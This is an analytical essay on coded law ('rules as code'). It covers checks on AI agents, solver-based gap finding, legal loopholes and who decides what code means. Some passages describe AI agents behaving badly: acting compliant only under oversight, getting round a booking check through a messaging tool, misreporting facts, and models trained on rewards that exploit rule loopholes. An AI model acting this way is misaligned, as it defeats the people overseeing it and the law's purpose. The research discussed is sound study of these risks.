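The strongest evidence that coded rules improve agents' behaviour comes from tests on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated each company's written policies into Datalog, a logic language related to Prolog, and used the code to check agents' actions. Agents with and without the checks had the same written policy in their instructions, so the comparison shows what the coded rules added. In cases where agents tried to break a policy, the checks improved compliance without reducing the number of tasks completed. They increased average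 running time by less than 7% and the cost of using the models by less than 4%.

Checks can even help agents finish more tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), agents worked with tools that would carry out forbidden actions, and one wrong change to a database could make the task impossible to complete. Short Python checks blocked such changes, so the agent could still try something else. This gives firms a commercial reason to use checks, regardless of their views on compliance.

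However, both studies tested company policies, not legislation. A company can reword a policy that is hard to encode, as it can with a contract, but the hotel cannot change the meaning of "emergency" in the legislation.

*Reason Less, Verify More* used hand-written checks, which would be slow to produce for a large body of rules. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that automatically compiles written policies into checks, then applies them in microseconds without calling a language model. The system would also enforce any mistake it made in translation. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends that people who did not write the rules write some of the tests.

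Several systems surveyed in *Think Before You Act* (2026) use a language model to do the checking. Such a model could assess whether a sick barman counts as an emergency, but different models might give different answers, as the judges in the He experiment did.

Checking each action separately can miss violations that involve several actions. If the law limited Leah to 40 hours a week, five nine-hour bookings, each lawful on its own, would put her over the limit. *ActPlane* (2026) tested 38 rules from software projects, 18 of which concerned relations between actions, such as running tests before saving a change to the project. A checker that looked for patterns in individual actions handled 86 of 190 test runs correctly. ActPlane's system keeps a record of the whole session. To enforce a weekly limit, the hotel's software would also need to keep a record of the week's bookings.

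### Proposals for enforcing public law

Three projects from 2026 address how to hold agents to public law or regulation, but none has shown that it makes them more compliant.

Blycha and colleagues propose the most ambitious system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Its users would enter each AI agent in an independent register and link it to an identified person or company. Software would check each action against the agent's "smart legal instruments", which could include a clause that applies whatever legislation, regulations and court decisions are in force at the time.

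For the hotel, an instrument might let the agent book staff for up to £200 a shift, and the clause would incorporate the ban on night work. If the legislature raised the age limit to 19 from 1 July, the check would use the new limit from that date. The register would also identify whose authority the agent was acting under, because the hotel's own software might not record this in a form that outsiders can trust.

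The difficulty is supplying the law, because a general system would need current, reliable versions of every rule that might apply to an agent's next action, and governments have coded only a small fraction of those. Blycha and colleagues allow for both fixed tests and "semantic evaluation", which could presumably use a language model where no code exists, but interpretation would then be uncertain again. They list empirical validation among their open questions.

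The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation, has narrower aims. In September 2026, its *Machine-readable governance* announced a project on policy-as-code, which means writing regulatory and internal rules in a form that data systems can evaluate. One concern is "purpose drift", the use of data for a purpose other than the one an organisation collected it for. For example, the hotel might have recorded Leah's date of birth for payroll, and its agent might later use it to send her birthday offers. The project will examine whether existing vocabularies, such as the Open Digital Rights Language, can express limits on purpose and apply them when an agent requests data. The ODI has announced worked examples and a review of the field, but no results yet.

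The Wolfram project has working code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* represents obligations, permissions and definitions as rules that turn one expression into another. For example, one rule gives a person who is 18 the legal status of adult, and another gives adults a duty to pay taxes. In a demonstration, a contract's rules extend into the operating code of a robotic guard dog, which can then give a symbolic justification for its actions that a person can audit.

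This shows that a programmer can write a contract's rule into an agent's code, but not how often an agent would break the rule without that code. The paper describes itself as exploratory. Unlike Turnip, the implementation doesn't cover duties that arise after a breach, such as giving Leah the next day off if she worked until 23:30.

### Whether capable models make coded law unnecessary

If a capable model can read the statute, the hotel may not need a coded version. Encoding takes time, the code needs maintenance, and most law will probably never exist in that form. Models are also improving quickly. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino tested about 45 models on one question about asset limits for American food assistance and found that newer ones did much better. In June 2026, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* reported that the best model answered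 only 71.7% of a wider set of food assistance questions correctly. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because performance had saturated, so that score is a poor guide to current models.

Some of the evidence for this objection comes from Aethis, a company that sells the alternative, a rules engine for AI agents. Aethis compared its engine with language models on 20 invented construction insurance cases. The engine got all 20 right, "by construction" in the company's words, and so did one configuration of GPT-5.4. Three other model configurations got 18 or 19. The difference in accuracy is small, and newer models have appeared since.

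Even if a model is just as accurate as coded law, the best argument for the code is that its answers are fixed and auditable. Aethis found that GPT-5.4's score on one set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although the model's name stayed the same. After such a change, a firm might be unable to reproduce in April a decision its agent made in March. If a hotel keeps the code and the facts it used, a labour inspector can run them again and see which provision produced the result.

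This reply is convincing for rules that a firm applies often and whose facts it can check, such as limits on age and hours. It is much weaker for deciding whether a barman's illness is an emergency, where coding the answer would only preserve somebody's guess. A capable model or a person should consider that question, and the hotel should record the reasons. Better models make coded law less necessary, but they also make it easier to write and test.

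### Wrong facts and no motive to obey

A correct rule does not help if the agent misdescribes the case. The staffing agent might report that no adult was available without having contacted the agency, or it might guess Leah's age. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tests for this kind of failure in tax filing. It gives an agent part of a taxpayer's information. The agent has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. DAPLab tested nine models and describes the task as still challenging.

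*NOMOS* reduces the problem by checking only tool results and what the user has said, which excludes the agent's own claims. If the hotel's software worked this way, the agent's assertion that there was an emergency would not count as evidence, but the manager could still write "this is an emergency", and Leah could have given a false date of birth. Excluding the agent's claims still seems worthwhile, because an inspector can question the manager and compare the staff record with a passport.

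An agent can also know the facts and the law and break the law anyway. Hernandez Delgado calls one version of this "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys during tests but not once oversight weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI systems will not follow the law by default and that current training methods cannot reliably make them do so. Hernandez Delgado replies that, if so, they have not shown why training an agent to obey the law would be easier than training it to follow human values. Both require the developer to make the agent act reliably on a constraint.

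The same argument applies to replacing legal prose with code. An agent may understand a rule more precisely when it is written as code, but that gives the agent no additional reason to comply, and an exact boundary can be easier to work around. Hernandez Delgado also discusses an unfinished proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to give agents an incentive. Trusted intermediaries would promise an agent something it wants in return for good performance. The proposal assumes that the agent has stable wants that people can identify and satisfy.

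A rules engine does little to constrain an agent that lacks a motive to obey the law, because the agent chooses whether to consult it and what to do with the answer. A separate check works whatever the agent's motives are, but only for actions that pass through it. Suppose the booking system rejects Leah for a shift, but the agent can also use the hotel's messaging service. The agent could text her to come in at 18:00 and leave the shift off the rota. To prevent this, the hotel would have to check those messages too or deny the agent access to the service.

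### A direct comparison

Nobody appears to have published a test comparing the same agents on the same tasks with ordinary legal text and with an official coded version of the legislation. The claim that coded law makes agents more compliant therefore rests largely on the company-policy experiments and on the assumption that their results would also hold for statutes.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give agents the same staffing tasks under four conditions: no legal information, the text of the statute, the text with a rules engine, and the text with a check on every booking. They would count unlawful bookings, lawful bookings that the software blocked, and shifts left unfilled. The count should include shifts arranged outside the booking system, since an agent could otherwise appear to comply by using another tool. The agent should have to look up some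 of the facts, and lawyers who did not write the code should decide which bookings were lawful.

The result would depend heavily on which rules were tested. A test that used only rules about ages and hours would favour coded law, because a database can supply both. At least some cases should depend on an open term such as "emergency", where the coded version needs a person to supply the answer and an agent reading the statute might do just as well.

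## Finding and exploiting gaps in exact rules

Faults are easier to find in exact rules, both for people who want to fix the rules and for people who want to get round them. A drafter can run a bill through a logic tool and find a case nobody considered, while there is still time to change the wording. An AI agent told to cut a firm's taxes can search the same rules for a result that parliament never wanted.

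### Checking a draft for gaps

Suppose the invented tax act gains a section on late payment. Under section 15(1), a person who pays less than 30 days late owes a £50 penalty. Under section 15(2), a person who pays more than 30 days late owes a £200 penalty. A reader could easily miss that a person who pays exactly 30 days late owes no penalty.

An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical statements true together. The coder writes d for the number of days and asks for a late payment that neither subsection covers:

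```
d > 0
not (d < 30)
not (d > 30)
```

The solver returns d = 30. Suppose the drafter then corrects both subsections, to "30 days or less" and "30 days or more". The solver now reports that the same query is *unsatisfiable*, meaning that it has no solution. But if the coder asks for a day on which both subsections apply, the solver again returns 30. That person now owes £50 under one subsection and £200 under the other. The drafter should have changed only one of them.

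*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the methods the solver Z3 uses for arithmetic this simple are sound, so an "unsatisfiable" result means that the formula has no solution. However, this guarantee covers only the formula, which may not match the statute. If the drafter writes "up to 30 days" and "31 days or more", and the coder declares d to be a whole number, the solver finds no gap. But a payment 30 days and six hours late falls between the two subsections unless the act counts only whole days.

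The coder also has to ask the solver the right question. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that uses a solver to test whether all the encoded provisions are consistent with one another. That test alone would miss the double penalty, because the two subsections can both hold as long as nobody pays exactly 30 days late. The coder must also mark which rules are exceptions, or the solver will treat the carers' exemption in section 12 as contradicting the general rule. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) describes a language for legal rules with keywords that show which rule takes priority.

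Encoding also forces a choice where "and", "or" and "not" are ambiguous. Waddington's 2023 article for the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel invents a provision that stops a "commercial operator" from selling alcohol if one of its managers has an unspent fraud conviction. The definition covers companies that trade for profit, but not one that is "a public house or a hotel". A program needs brackets, and there are two places to put them:

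```
not (public_house or hotel)
(not public_house) or hotel
```

The two versions give different results only for hotels. Nearly every reader would choose the first, which excludes hotels from the definition. Under that reading, a hotel company whose manager is a convicted fraudster can keep selling alcohol. The official who asked for the law may have wanted that, or may be alarmed by it. Waddington wants drafters to test a draft against such scenarios so that they and the official discover any difference in how they read it. He gives Covid-19 restrictions as an example of the risk, because governments added exceptions so quickly that it became very difficult to track how they interacted.

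Most of the documented problems are in laws already in force. One is the gap in the British Nationality Act concerning abandoned babies whose parents later turn up. In *When logic lays down the law*, Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and del Castillo Tierz (2018) used a road transport regulation to show that even laws meant for automatic enforcement can be ambiguous, and rewrote parts of the regulation in logic. In *SSRN Review & Roundup*, Marks (2026) reviews tax scholar Sarah Lawsky's article on inconsistencies in legal languages and notes that the US tax code has both gaps and overlapping provisions.

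Bills that changed because somebody encoded them are much harder to find. Few projects have coded law before enactment, and drafters rarely publicise mistakes they have corrected. A drafting office could provide evidence with little effort by logging each fault that encoding reveals and whether the wording changed.

### Machines that find loopholes

People were exploiting exact limits long before language models could help. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from American export controls. In 2022, the United States restricted chips by the speed of their connections. Nvidia designed new chips to get around the limit, and the government tightened it the next year. When the government extended controls to firms at least 50% owned by a listed company, shell companies appeared that were 49.9% owned by one.

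Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes merely because training rewarded it for good results. They reconstructed 32 real sets of rules as they stood before anyone closed certain known loopholes, and added 40 invented sets. The model, Qwen3-30B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model estimated what each plan would achieve, and training rewarded the better ones. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

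One set of rules came from an airline's contract with its passengers, and the model earned a point for every dollar it saved. It proposed "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a cheaper trip to a city beyond the real destination and gets off at the connection. It also recommended taking only hand luggage and keeping such bookings off frequent flyer accounts.

On the real rules, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that later amendments closed. But the untrained model found 54% when it wrote the same number of plans, so training accounts for only a small part of the result. Regulators, journalists and forum users had already documented these loopholes, and the model's pretraining data probably included some of their accounts. Memorization would have helped much less with the invented rules. There, training did no better than the best of the simpler methods, but every method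 still found between 44% and 61% of the loopholes, which is a lot for a fairly small model.

When Liu and colleagues extended five of the experiments to 100 rounds, scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing even as more rules were added. Later plans often used the same trick, adapted to fit the new rules' wording. The model often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to seek a high score.

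Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used language models to look for flaws in current German law. In late October they reported "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. They published only examples they thought nobody could use to cause serious harm, including three from government regulations.

Under the German constitution, a regulation must cite the statutory power it is based on, and any provision that the cited power does not cover is void. One of the three examples makes the working papers of an expert council on occupational diseases confidential. The government's power to regulate the council's organisation is in subsection (1a) of the statute, but the amending regulation of 16 July 2026 cites only subsection (1). Someone who wanted the papers could argue that the confidentiality rule is void.

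Readers can check the citation because Ringe and Folkerts reproduce the relevant passages and link to the originals. The legal conclusion is less certain, and they say only that the rule may be void. The government could reply that subsection (1a) itself refers to "the regulation under subsection 1", so citing subsection (1) was enough. If every provision in a draft regulation were linked to the legal power that authorizes it, simple software could compare those links with the citations before the regulation took effect.

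This flaw would matter only if somebody brought a challenge. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, worry more about undiscovered flaws that could cause serious disruption immediately, without a lawsuit. Their case study is Australia's 2017 crisis, when several members of parliament turned out to hold a second citizenship, which the constitution forbids, and lost their seats.

### The comparison with software

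The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in a 2021 essay that AI would find ways to hack the legal system. His *New Book* describes the tax code as a series of algorithms that take facts about a person's income and produce the amount owed. On this view, loopholes are vulnerabilities and avoidance strategies are exploits. His *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) presents the German findings as demonstrations of the idea, though he considers it "still in its early stages".

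In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026), a legal philosopher at Yale, starts from formal verification, the use of logic to prove that software behaves as it should. He recalls a class on theorem provers and model checkers. A model checker explores the states a program can reach and looks for one that its designers want to rule out. Microsoft used one to find faults in device drivers, which had been a common cause of Windows crashes.

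A tax office could use the same approach on coded law by specifying an unwanted result, such as a person who earns £50,000 and pays no tax, and having the tool search for a series of lawful steps that produces it. A tax adviser could run the same search and sell the answer. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* summarises an interview in which Shapiro treats this dual use as inevitable. One of his examples is the clothing retailer J.Crew, which used the terms of its loans to move valuable trademarks out of its lenders' reach. Shapiro's own company translates rules on employee benefits into logic, but he thinks it would be a mistake to do the same with negligence or due process.

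Coded law would make gaps easier to find, but it isn't essential. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) note that if tax law were perfectly translated into code, a simulation could find tax strategies. They doubted that anyone could encode enough law for this, and gave language models the ordinary legal texts instead. OpenAI's o1-preview, already an old model, produced a tax strategy that appeared new and workable.

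### Purpose and anti-avoidance rules

The comparison with software has an important weakness, because a court can refuse to read a statute in a way that defeats its purpose, whereas a faulty device driver crashes the computer whatever its programmer intended.

Suppose a consultant who earns £50,000 sets up five companies and has clients pay £10,000 to each. Legislation normally uses "person" to include companies, which Waddington calls a huge stumbling block for lay readers, so section 12(1) applies to each one separately. No company has more than £10,000, so none owes anything. Without the companies, the consultant would owe £8,000.

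Many countries have *anti-avoidance rules* for such schemes. A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority or court cancel the tax saving even if every step complied with the detailed provisions. The British version, in the Finance Act 2013, applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions. Under such a rule, the tax office could ignore the five companies and charge the £8,000.

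Such a rule is hard to encode because somebody has to decide why the consultant set up the companies, what the consultant would have done otherwise, and what parliament wanted the £10,000 threshold to achieve. None of this appears on a tax return. A coder could write a narrower rule that treats companies as one person if the same owner holds more than 50% of each, but the consultant could avoid it by giving half the shares to a sister. The general rule deters people partly because they cannot calculate where it stops applying. Code can still help by detecting five companies with one owner and incomes of exactly £10,000 each, and sending the case to an official.

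An anti-avoidance rule works only if someone applies it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a *viable* tax strategy, which has enough legal support that it may avoid penalties, from a *correct* one, which would succeed in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope to escape an audit. If software assesses the five companies and no official looks at them together, the software's assessment stands and the consultant keeps the £8,000, even though Parliament's purpose would prevail in court. Similarly, if a software check is the only control on an AI agent, the agent can do anything the coded rules fail to forbid.

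Courts do not always put a rule's purpose above its wording either. Judges are generally reluctant to extend a criminal offence beyond its wording. The German citation requirement is a formality that protects against government overreach, so a court might enforce it even though the confidentiality rule's purpose is clear.

Coding a numerical rule adds no new boundary, since the £10,000 threshold was just as exact in the statute. The risk is greater when a coder replaces a standard with a number. Under the £200 hardship test, a person with £205 a week after rent could pay a relative £10 more in rent and have their tax cancelled. An official judging whether the person faced serious hardship would probably recognise the ploy.

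### Whether to publish the code

*Can we rely on law* identifies advantages for both lawmakers and the private firms looking for loopholes. Lawmakers can spend months testing a draft in private, amend the law later, and require people to disclose new tax schemes, as the United Kingdom does. But firms adopt new tools faster, can keep their plans secret, and may need only one successful loophole. Three months after lawmakers test a bill with the best model available, firms may have a better one.

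The number of schemes could also become a problem. Courts can apply a broad standard case by case while unusual schemes are rare, but this would be harder if thousands of people each had a plausible new one. Many of the schemes would be bad, but tax officials would still have to answer the arguments for them. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered 36 known strategies so that they could not work, three leading models of 2025 still classified between 12 and 20 of them as viable.

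Keeping the code secret would do little to prevent this, because the statute is public and a wealthy taxpayer can pay someone to encode it or use a language model to search the text. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of expert work to set out and verify each known strategy, in a field where many lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Published code would mainly help people who cannot afford such work, including small-scale tax avoiders but also academics, charities and journalists who might report a fault. Publication therefore seems the better choice for coded law. A tax office has a stronger case for keeping secret the criteria it uses to select returns for investigation, since these are not law and would show the consultant how to avoid attention.

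It probably matters more when a government searches for loopholes than whether it publishes the code. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method to test rules before they take effect, with human experts checking the results. In their experiment on American drug patents, the system first proposed fixes matching reforms from 2003 and 2013, then others that Congress has considered but not passed. A government could also publish the code with the bill and invite outsiders to look for loopholes. If it waits until the act is in force, people can exploit the loopholes while parliament debates how to close them.

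## Who decides what coded law means

Critics of coded law argue that encoding moves interpretive authority from courts to engineers. When a provision is ambiguous, the programmer has to choose one reading, and the software applies it to everyone affected before any judge has considered the point. Few of those people ever see the choice. Parliament is also much less likely to hear about it than about a loophole, which it can close by amending the rule.

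Whoever encodes a law may have to choose among many readings of it. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, mention a two-sentence provision whose syntax alone allows 48 readings, some more plausible than others. They encoded an Australian law on the sale of financial products, along with the regulator's guide to it, and found that the plain words left a range of points open. Many coders have dealt with such points by reading the text as literally as they can, but a literal reading is also a choice, and Australian courts might reject it because they read statutory words in context.

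### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

*Technological Due Process* (Danielle Citron, 2008) gives the best-known example of programmers changing legal rules when they coded them. Colorado used a computer system to determine who qualified for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits, and between September 2004 and April 2007 programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if they exceeded income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. It denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility", and it cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, which Colorado law did not allow. Other errors gave people benefits they did not qualify for, such as food stamps for students who worked too few hours. A newspaper reported the problem for cancer patients in May 2005, but the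 state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, so people were formally in charge. Citron argues that they accepted so many errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Some caseworkers did recognise errors and entered fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

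The example is not clear evidence about interpretation. An income limit that appears in no statute is a mistake, not a debatable reading, and any lawyer who knew the field could have spotted it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes most of the erroneous rules in American benefits systems to mistake or inattention. But Colorado's system also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, which is closer to a new policy. Citron requested the programmers' notes under freedom of information law but received only their later corrections, so she could not tell whether programmers or officials had thought of the question. Wrong code had displaced the statute for years, although nobody had claimed authority to change the law.

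### Law that people can argue with

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels, sees a problem even with accurate code. Under an ordinary statute, parliament enacts the words, officials and citizens work out what they mean for a particular case, and a court has the final say. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that code folds these stages "into one stroke". Because words allow more than one reading, whoever applies them has to give reasons, which the other side can dispute before an independent judge. In her view, better drafting should not remove this ambiguity, because it allows people to contest the government's view of the law.

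Hildebrandt asks what happens when people have to describe their situation in terms that do not fit it. A Florida case that Citron also describes suggests an answer. State law let relatives who were raising a child claim cash assistance on the child's behalf. In 2005 people could apply only online, and the form's menu had no option for such relatives. No official had refused them or given a reason they could dispute, and caseworkers could not overrule the form. The department agreed to change the form only when it settled a lawsuit.

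Laurence Diver, who worked with Hildebrandt on the COHUBICOL research project, calls the danger "computational legalism". COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism* describes legalism as the view that citizens should follow the rules as they find them and ask only whether an authorised institution declared and published them. Code makes this attitude hard to avoid because it applies a rule immediately, leaving no time for anyone to question it.

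Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, also objects to the usual remedy of keeping a human in the loop. If coders decide where a person may intervene, they control both the rule and when people can depart from it. He cites Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. The Child Poverty Action Group found that its software diverged from the legislation and prevented officials from using workarounds, such as accepting a claim early when fairness called for it. The group thought more careful design could have avoided some of these problems. Diver still thinks some approaches to coding law could strengthen legal protection. He later joined Jersey's project and set up its website.

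### Law that few people read

Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law in Sydney, replies in *Rules as code, the rule of law, and the problem of complex legislation* (2025) that Hildebrandt and Diver are defending a way of using law that has largely disappeared. She thinks statutes are now so long and numerous that hardly anyone reads them with the care the critics have in mind. Officials work from internal guides, and the public uses online tools. Much legislation already consists of intricate if-then rules, so coding it would remove less discretion than the critics assume.

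Crawford also argues that people need to know the law in advance, even if they can contest a decision afterwards. Someone who never learns that a benefit exists has no decision to contest. A lawyer could tell them, but few people would pay for legal advice every time they deal with a government office.

Crawford agrees that coders lack constitutional authority, and wants legislatures to write statutes that leave coders fewer choices. This would help with an ambiguous date or an undefined "week", but it would have helped less in Colorado, where programmers got fairly precise rules wrong. It also doesn't fully answer Hildebrandt, because the people who depend most on an online tool are often those who most need a way to challenge its mistakes. But Crawford is right that a statute nobody can follow also gives those people little protection.

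Jason Morris, who created the coding tool Blawx, thinks critics hold code to a standard that nothing else meets. In *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, he argues that laws have no meaning apart from interpretation, so calling an encoding an interpretation is not a criticism. Officials already choose readings, sometimes without noticing. Coding forces them to state the choice and makes it easier to test. A computer can easily work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which a lawyer will not do.

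In *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020), the Australian legal scholar Jeffrey Barnes observes that officials and practising lawyers do most of the work of interpreting statutes, while courts do only a small share. This supports Morris, and it means that encoding probably takes more practical authority from the officials who write guidance than from judges.

The change still matters because guidance is easier to depart from than code. A caseworker who thinks the manual is wrong can ask the legal department or make an exception, whereas caseworkers in Colorado had to invent facts to get around the code.

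### What legal status the code could have

The amount of authority that coders gain also depends on what the law says about their code. It could have any of four statuses:

| Status of the code | If the code and the text differ | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The code prevails | Parliament, by amending it; a court only by interpreting the code or holding it invalid |
| Presumed correct | The code prevails until somebody proves it wrong | The body that publishes it, or a court after a challenge |
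| Explanatory | The text prevails | The body that publishes it; a court can disregard the code |
| Private | The text prevails | The owner; a court can reject the result in a dispute |

#### Binding code

CRLP reports that a minority of the movement wants code to be the official source of law, with software generating the English version from it. Wong's *Rules as code* (2020) places this idea at the fifth level of a seven-level scale.

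Mowbray and colleagues describe a less radical version, in which the same sentences serve as both statute and program, and they rewrote a New South Wales act on hairdressers in this form. They argue that the government would have to treat the program's conclusions as authoritative statements of the law for the approach to have its full effect, or at least guarantee that nobody would be worse off for relying on them. They think governments would probably make code authoritative for only a few existing statutes, such as those that consumers rely on heavily and would often consult the program about.

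A single text avoids conflicts between versions, but a court can still interpret it differently from the program. The rewritten act exempts anyone who acts as a hairdresser when "providing care for elderly or disabled people". Users can tell the program whether this describes them, but the program cannot determine whether a volunteer who trims hair at a lunch club is providing care. If the volunteer answers yes and the program concludes that they need no qualification, a government that stands by that conclusion also accepts the volunteer's view of "care". The government can treat the program's handling of "and" and "or" as authoritative without much trouble, but it cannot do the same for ordinary words such as "care".

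Barnes cannot see how binding code would be feasible. In Australia, a law that stopped courts from deciding for themselves what a statute means would breach the separation of powers. Even if such a law were valid, courts would still have to decide what to do when coded provisions conflicted, something unforeseen happened or a programmer had made a mistake.

Diver also points out that a judge who finds a gap in binding code will presumably write the judgment in prose. A coder, probably working for the government, then has to interpret the judgment and change the code, and somebody may challenge that interpretation too. A similar problem arises when agencies rewrite their guidance after losing a case, but anyone can compare the new guidance with the statute. If the code is itself the statute, there is nothing else to compare it with. Diver concludes that code should never have legal effect.

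New Zealand researchers Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes reached a similar view. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) reports their finding that passing legislation in code would undermine the courts and give the government too much power. They still think coded models of statutes can improve public services and access to justice, provided the models stay subordinate to the written law. They even recommend redrafting the Resource Management Act, New Zealand's main planning law, so that computers can process as many applications as possible.

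#### Code that is presumed correct

A presumption that the code is correct puts the burden of proof on the person least able to meet it. If the invented tax program wrongly charges a carer £900, the carer has to show where it misread section 12, and an expert who can do that might cost several times the disputed tax. Citron notes that American courts weigh the cost of a fuller hearing against its benefits, and would probably refuse to require such an expert. She wants them to count the benefit to thousands of other people if the expert found a faulty rule.

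A presumption that protects only the citizen would be much fairer. Crawford points to tax rulings in Australia and the United Kingdom, which can already bind the tax authority. She is unsure whether governments could extend this to every online tool, partly because they may not keep records of what each tool told each user. Such a presumption would also let a department's mistake override what parliament enacted, at least for the people who relied on it.

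#### Explanatory and private code

Most people in the movement want the code to be explanatory only. Barnes compares it to the worked examples in some statutes, which give an answer for stated facts. If an example conflicts with the rule, the rule prevails. A court could treat a program this way only if the program's answers were reasonably attributable to parliament, so ordinary members would have to be able to follow the analysis. Code that a government writes after enactment, which describes most coded law so far, would not qualify because courts would regard it as self-serving.

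Private code, such as a bank's compliance software, has no official standing, but its owner decides when to change it. A customer who thinks the code misstates the law can complain to the bank or go to court, though most will do neither.

### Jersey's layers

Jersey's drafting office wants to keep these kinds of code apart by building them up in layers, with the most contestable assumptions at the top. CRLP uses the example of banks vetting new customers. Suppose a simplified law requires a bank to make extra checks on any customer who "presents a higher risk" of money laundering. The layers might be:

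| Who adds the layer | What the layer adds |
|---|---|
| Drafting office | If the customer presents a higher risk, the bank must make extra checks |
| Government department | A customer who holds public office presents a higher risk |
| Regulator | So does a business that takes most of its income in cash |
| Bank | Refuse small cash businesses, because the checks cost more than the account earns |

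Suppose a bank's software refuses a small café owner's application for an account. If the layers are combined in one program, a clerk may tell the owner that "the regulations" do not allow the account. If the layers are separate and labelled, the owner can see that the law requires only extra checks and that the refusal is the bank's own policy. A court is unlikely to reject the drafting office's layer, which only rearranges the statute, but it might well decide that taking cash does not by itself create a higher risk.

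CRLP complains that many technologists speak of "government regulations" as if the government could decide what they mean. In Commonwealth countries the courts decide that, even when a minister made the regulations. The layers make this visible, because the department's code is only the department's view of what the regulations mean.

But the safest layer is the least useful to a machine. The drafting office's version cannot classify the café and can only return the question of whether it presents a higher risk. The bank needs an answer, so it has to rely on the upper layers, which contain the contestable assumptions. Separating the layers helps people find and dispute those assumptions but does not reduce the number of decisions that depend on them.

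### Whether code can leave interpretation alone

The OECD has become more cautious about the status of code. Its June 2020 draft of *Cracking the code*, quoted in Barnes and colleagues' collection, proposed an "authoritative version of rules in software code". That October, an OECD summary (2020) called the coded version "official". The 2026 consultation says that the text remains binding and that law as code does not affect its interpretation.

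The claim that explanatory code does not affect interpretation can be true of what courts must do, since a judge can ignore the code without giving anyone grounds to object under the OECD's definition. It is hard to believe as a prediction about everyone else. Elsewhere in the consultation, the OECD expects public authorities, courts, digital applications and AI systems to share the code as a common reference, and expects the code to eliminate the gap between legal text and practical application. If the shared code leads two agencies that now read a rule differently to read it the same way, it has affected interpretation, and that effect is a large part of its appeal.

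Officials and the public will probably follow the code whatever its status. Crawford and her colleague Janina Boughey found tens of automated tools in Australia and the United Kingdom that inform people about their legal position on subjects from tax to business licences. They argue that users are likely to treat the answers as the law. Most of the tools had a disclaimer, but Crawford doubts that this solves the problem, because the tool is of little use to people who believe the warning, and those who ignore it may rely on an answer that a court would reject.

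Diver, drawing on Waddington, suggests that designers make clear whether a tool tells users what an act says or what their rights are. This could help a careful user but is unlikely to help a machine. When the hotel's staffing agent receives the answer "prohibited", it could in principle read the statute and disagree. A separate check that blocks the booking cannot do this, so for an agent under such a check, the code is in practice the law until a person changes it.

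The OECD lists courts as users of coded law, which is awkward because courts are supposed to correct wrong readings. Hildebrandt asks what would happen if judges used the same software as prosecutors. A judge who consults the official code to decide whether it is right is no longer an independent check on it. Courts could reasonably use the code to calculate an undisputed sum, but in a dispute about meaning they should start from the legislative text.

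### Who the engineers are

Engineers hold very different positions. In Colorado, a contractor called EDS designed and ran the benefits system, while programmers employed by the state maintained the tables that held the rules. Officials can also shape code without writing any. Citron notes that software may automate a local office's informal, unpublished practices. In Massachusetts, according to a legal aid worker she cites, technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate, and so influenced policy before there was a rule to interpret.

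Civil servants at least answer to ministers, who answer to parliament, whereas a vendor is accountable mainly through its contract. A few vendors can also have a lot of influence. By the time Citron wrote, 38 states had hired contractors to build and oversee their Medicaid systems, and 20 of them had hired the same one, EDS. If a vendor reuses its code, one misreading of the law can spread to many jurisdictions whose legislatures never agreed to share a rule.

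An agency that does not control its coded rules may also be unable to correct them quickly. The OECD lists dependence on individual systems and providers among the problems that shared public code should solve. Shared code would help only if the agency can take its rules to another supplier. If the rules exist only in a vendor's private format, a new supplier has to interpret the statute from scratch, and the earlier interpretive choices and the reasons for them are lost. Contracts should therefore give the public body the coded rules, the tests and the record of interpretive choices in a form that other software can read. This will matter in Germany too, where the ministry's tender allows suppliers to offer help with turning provisions into models.

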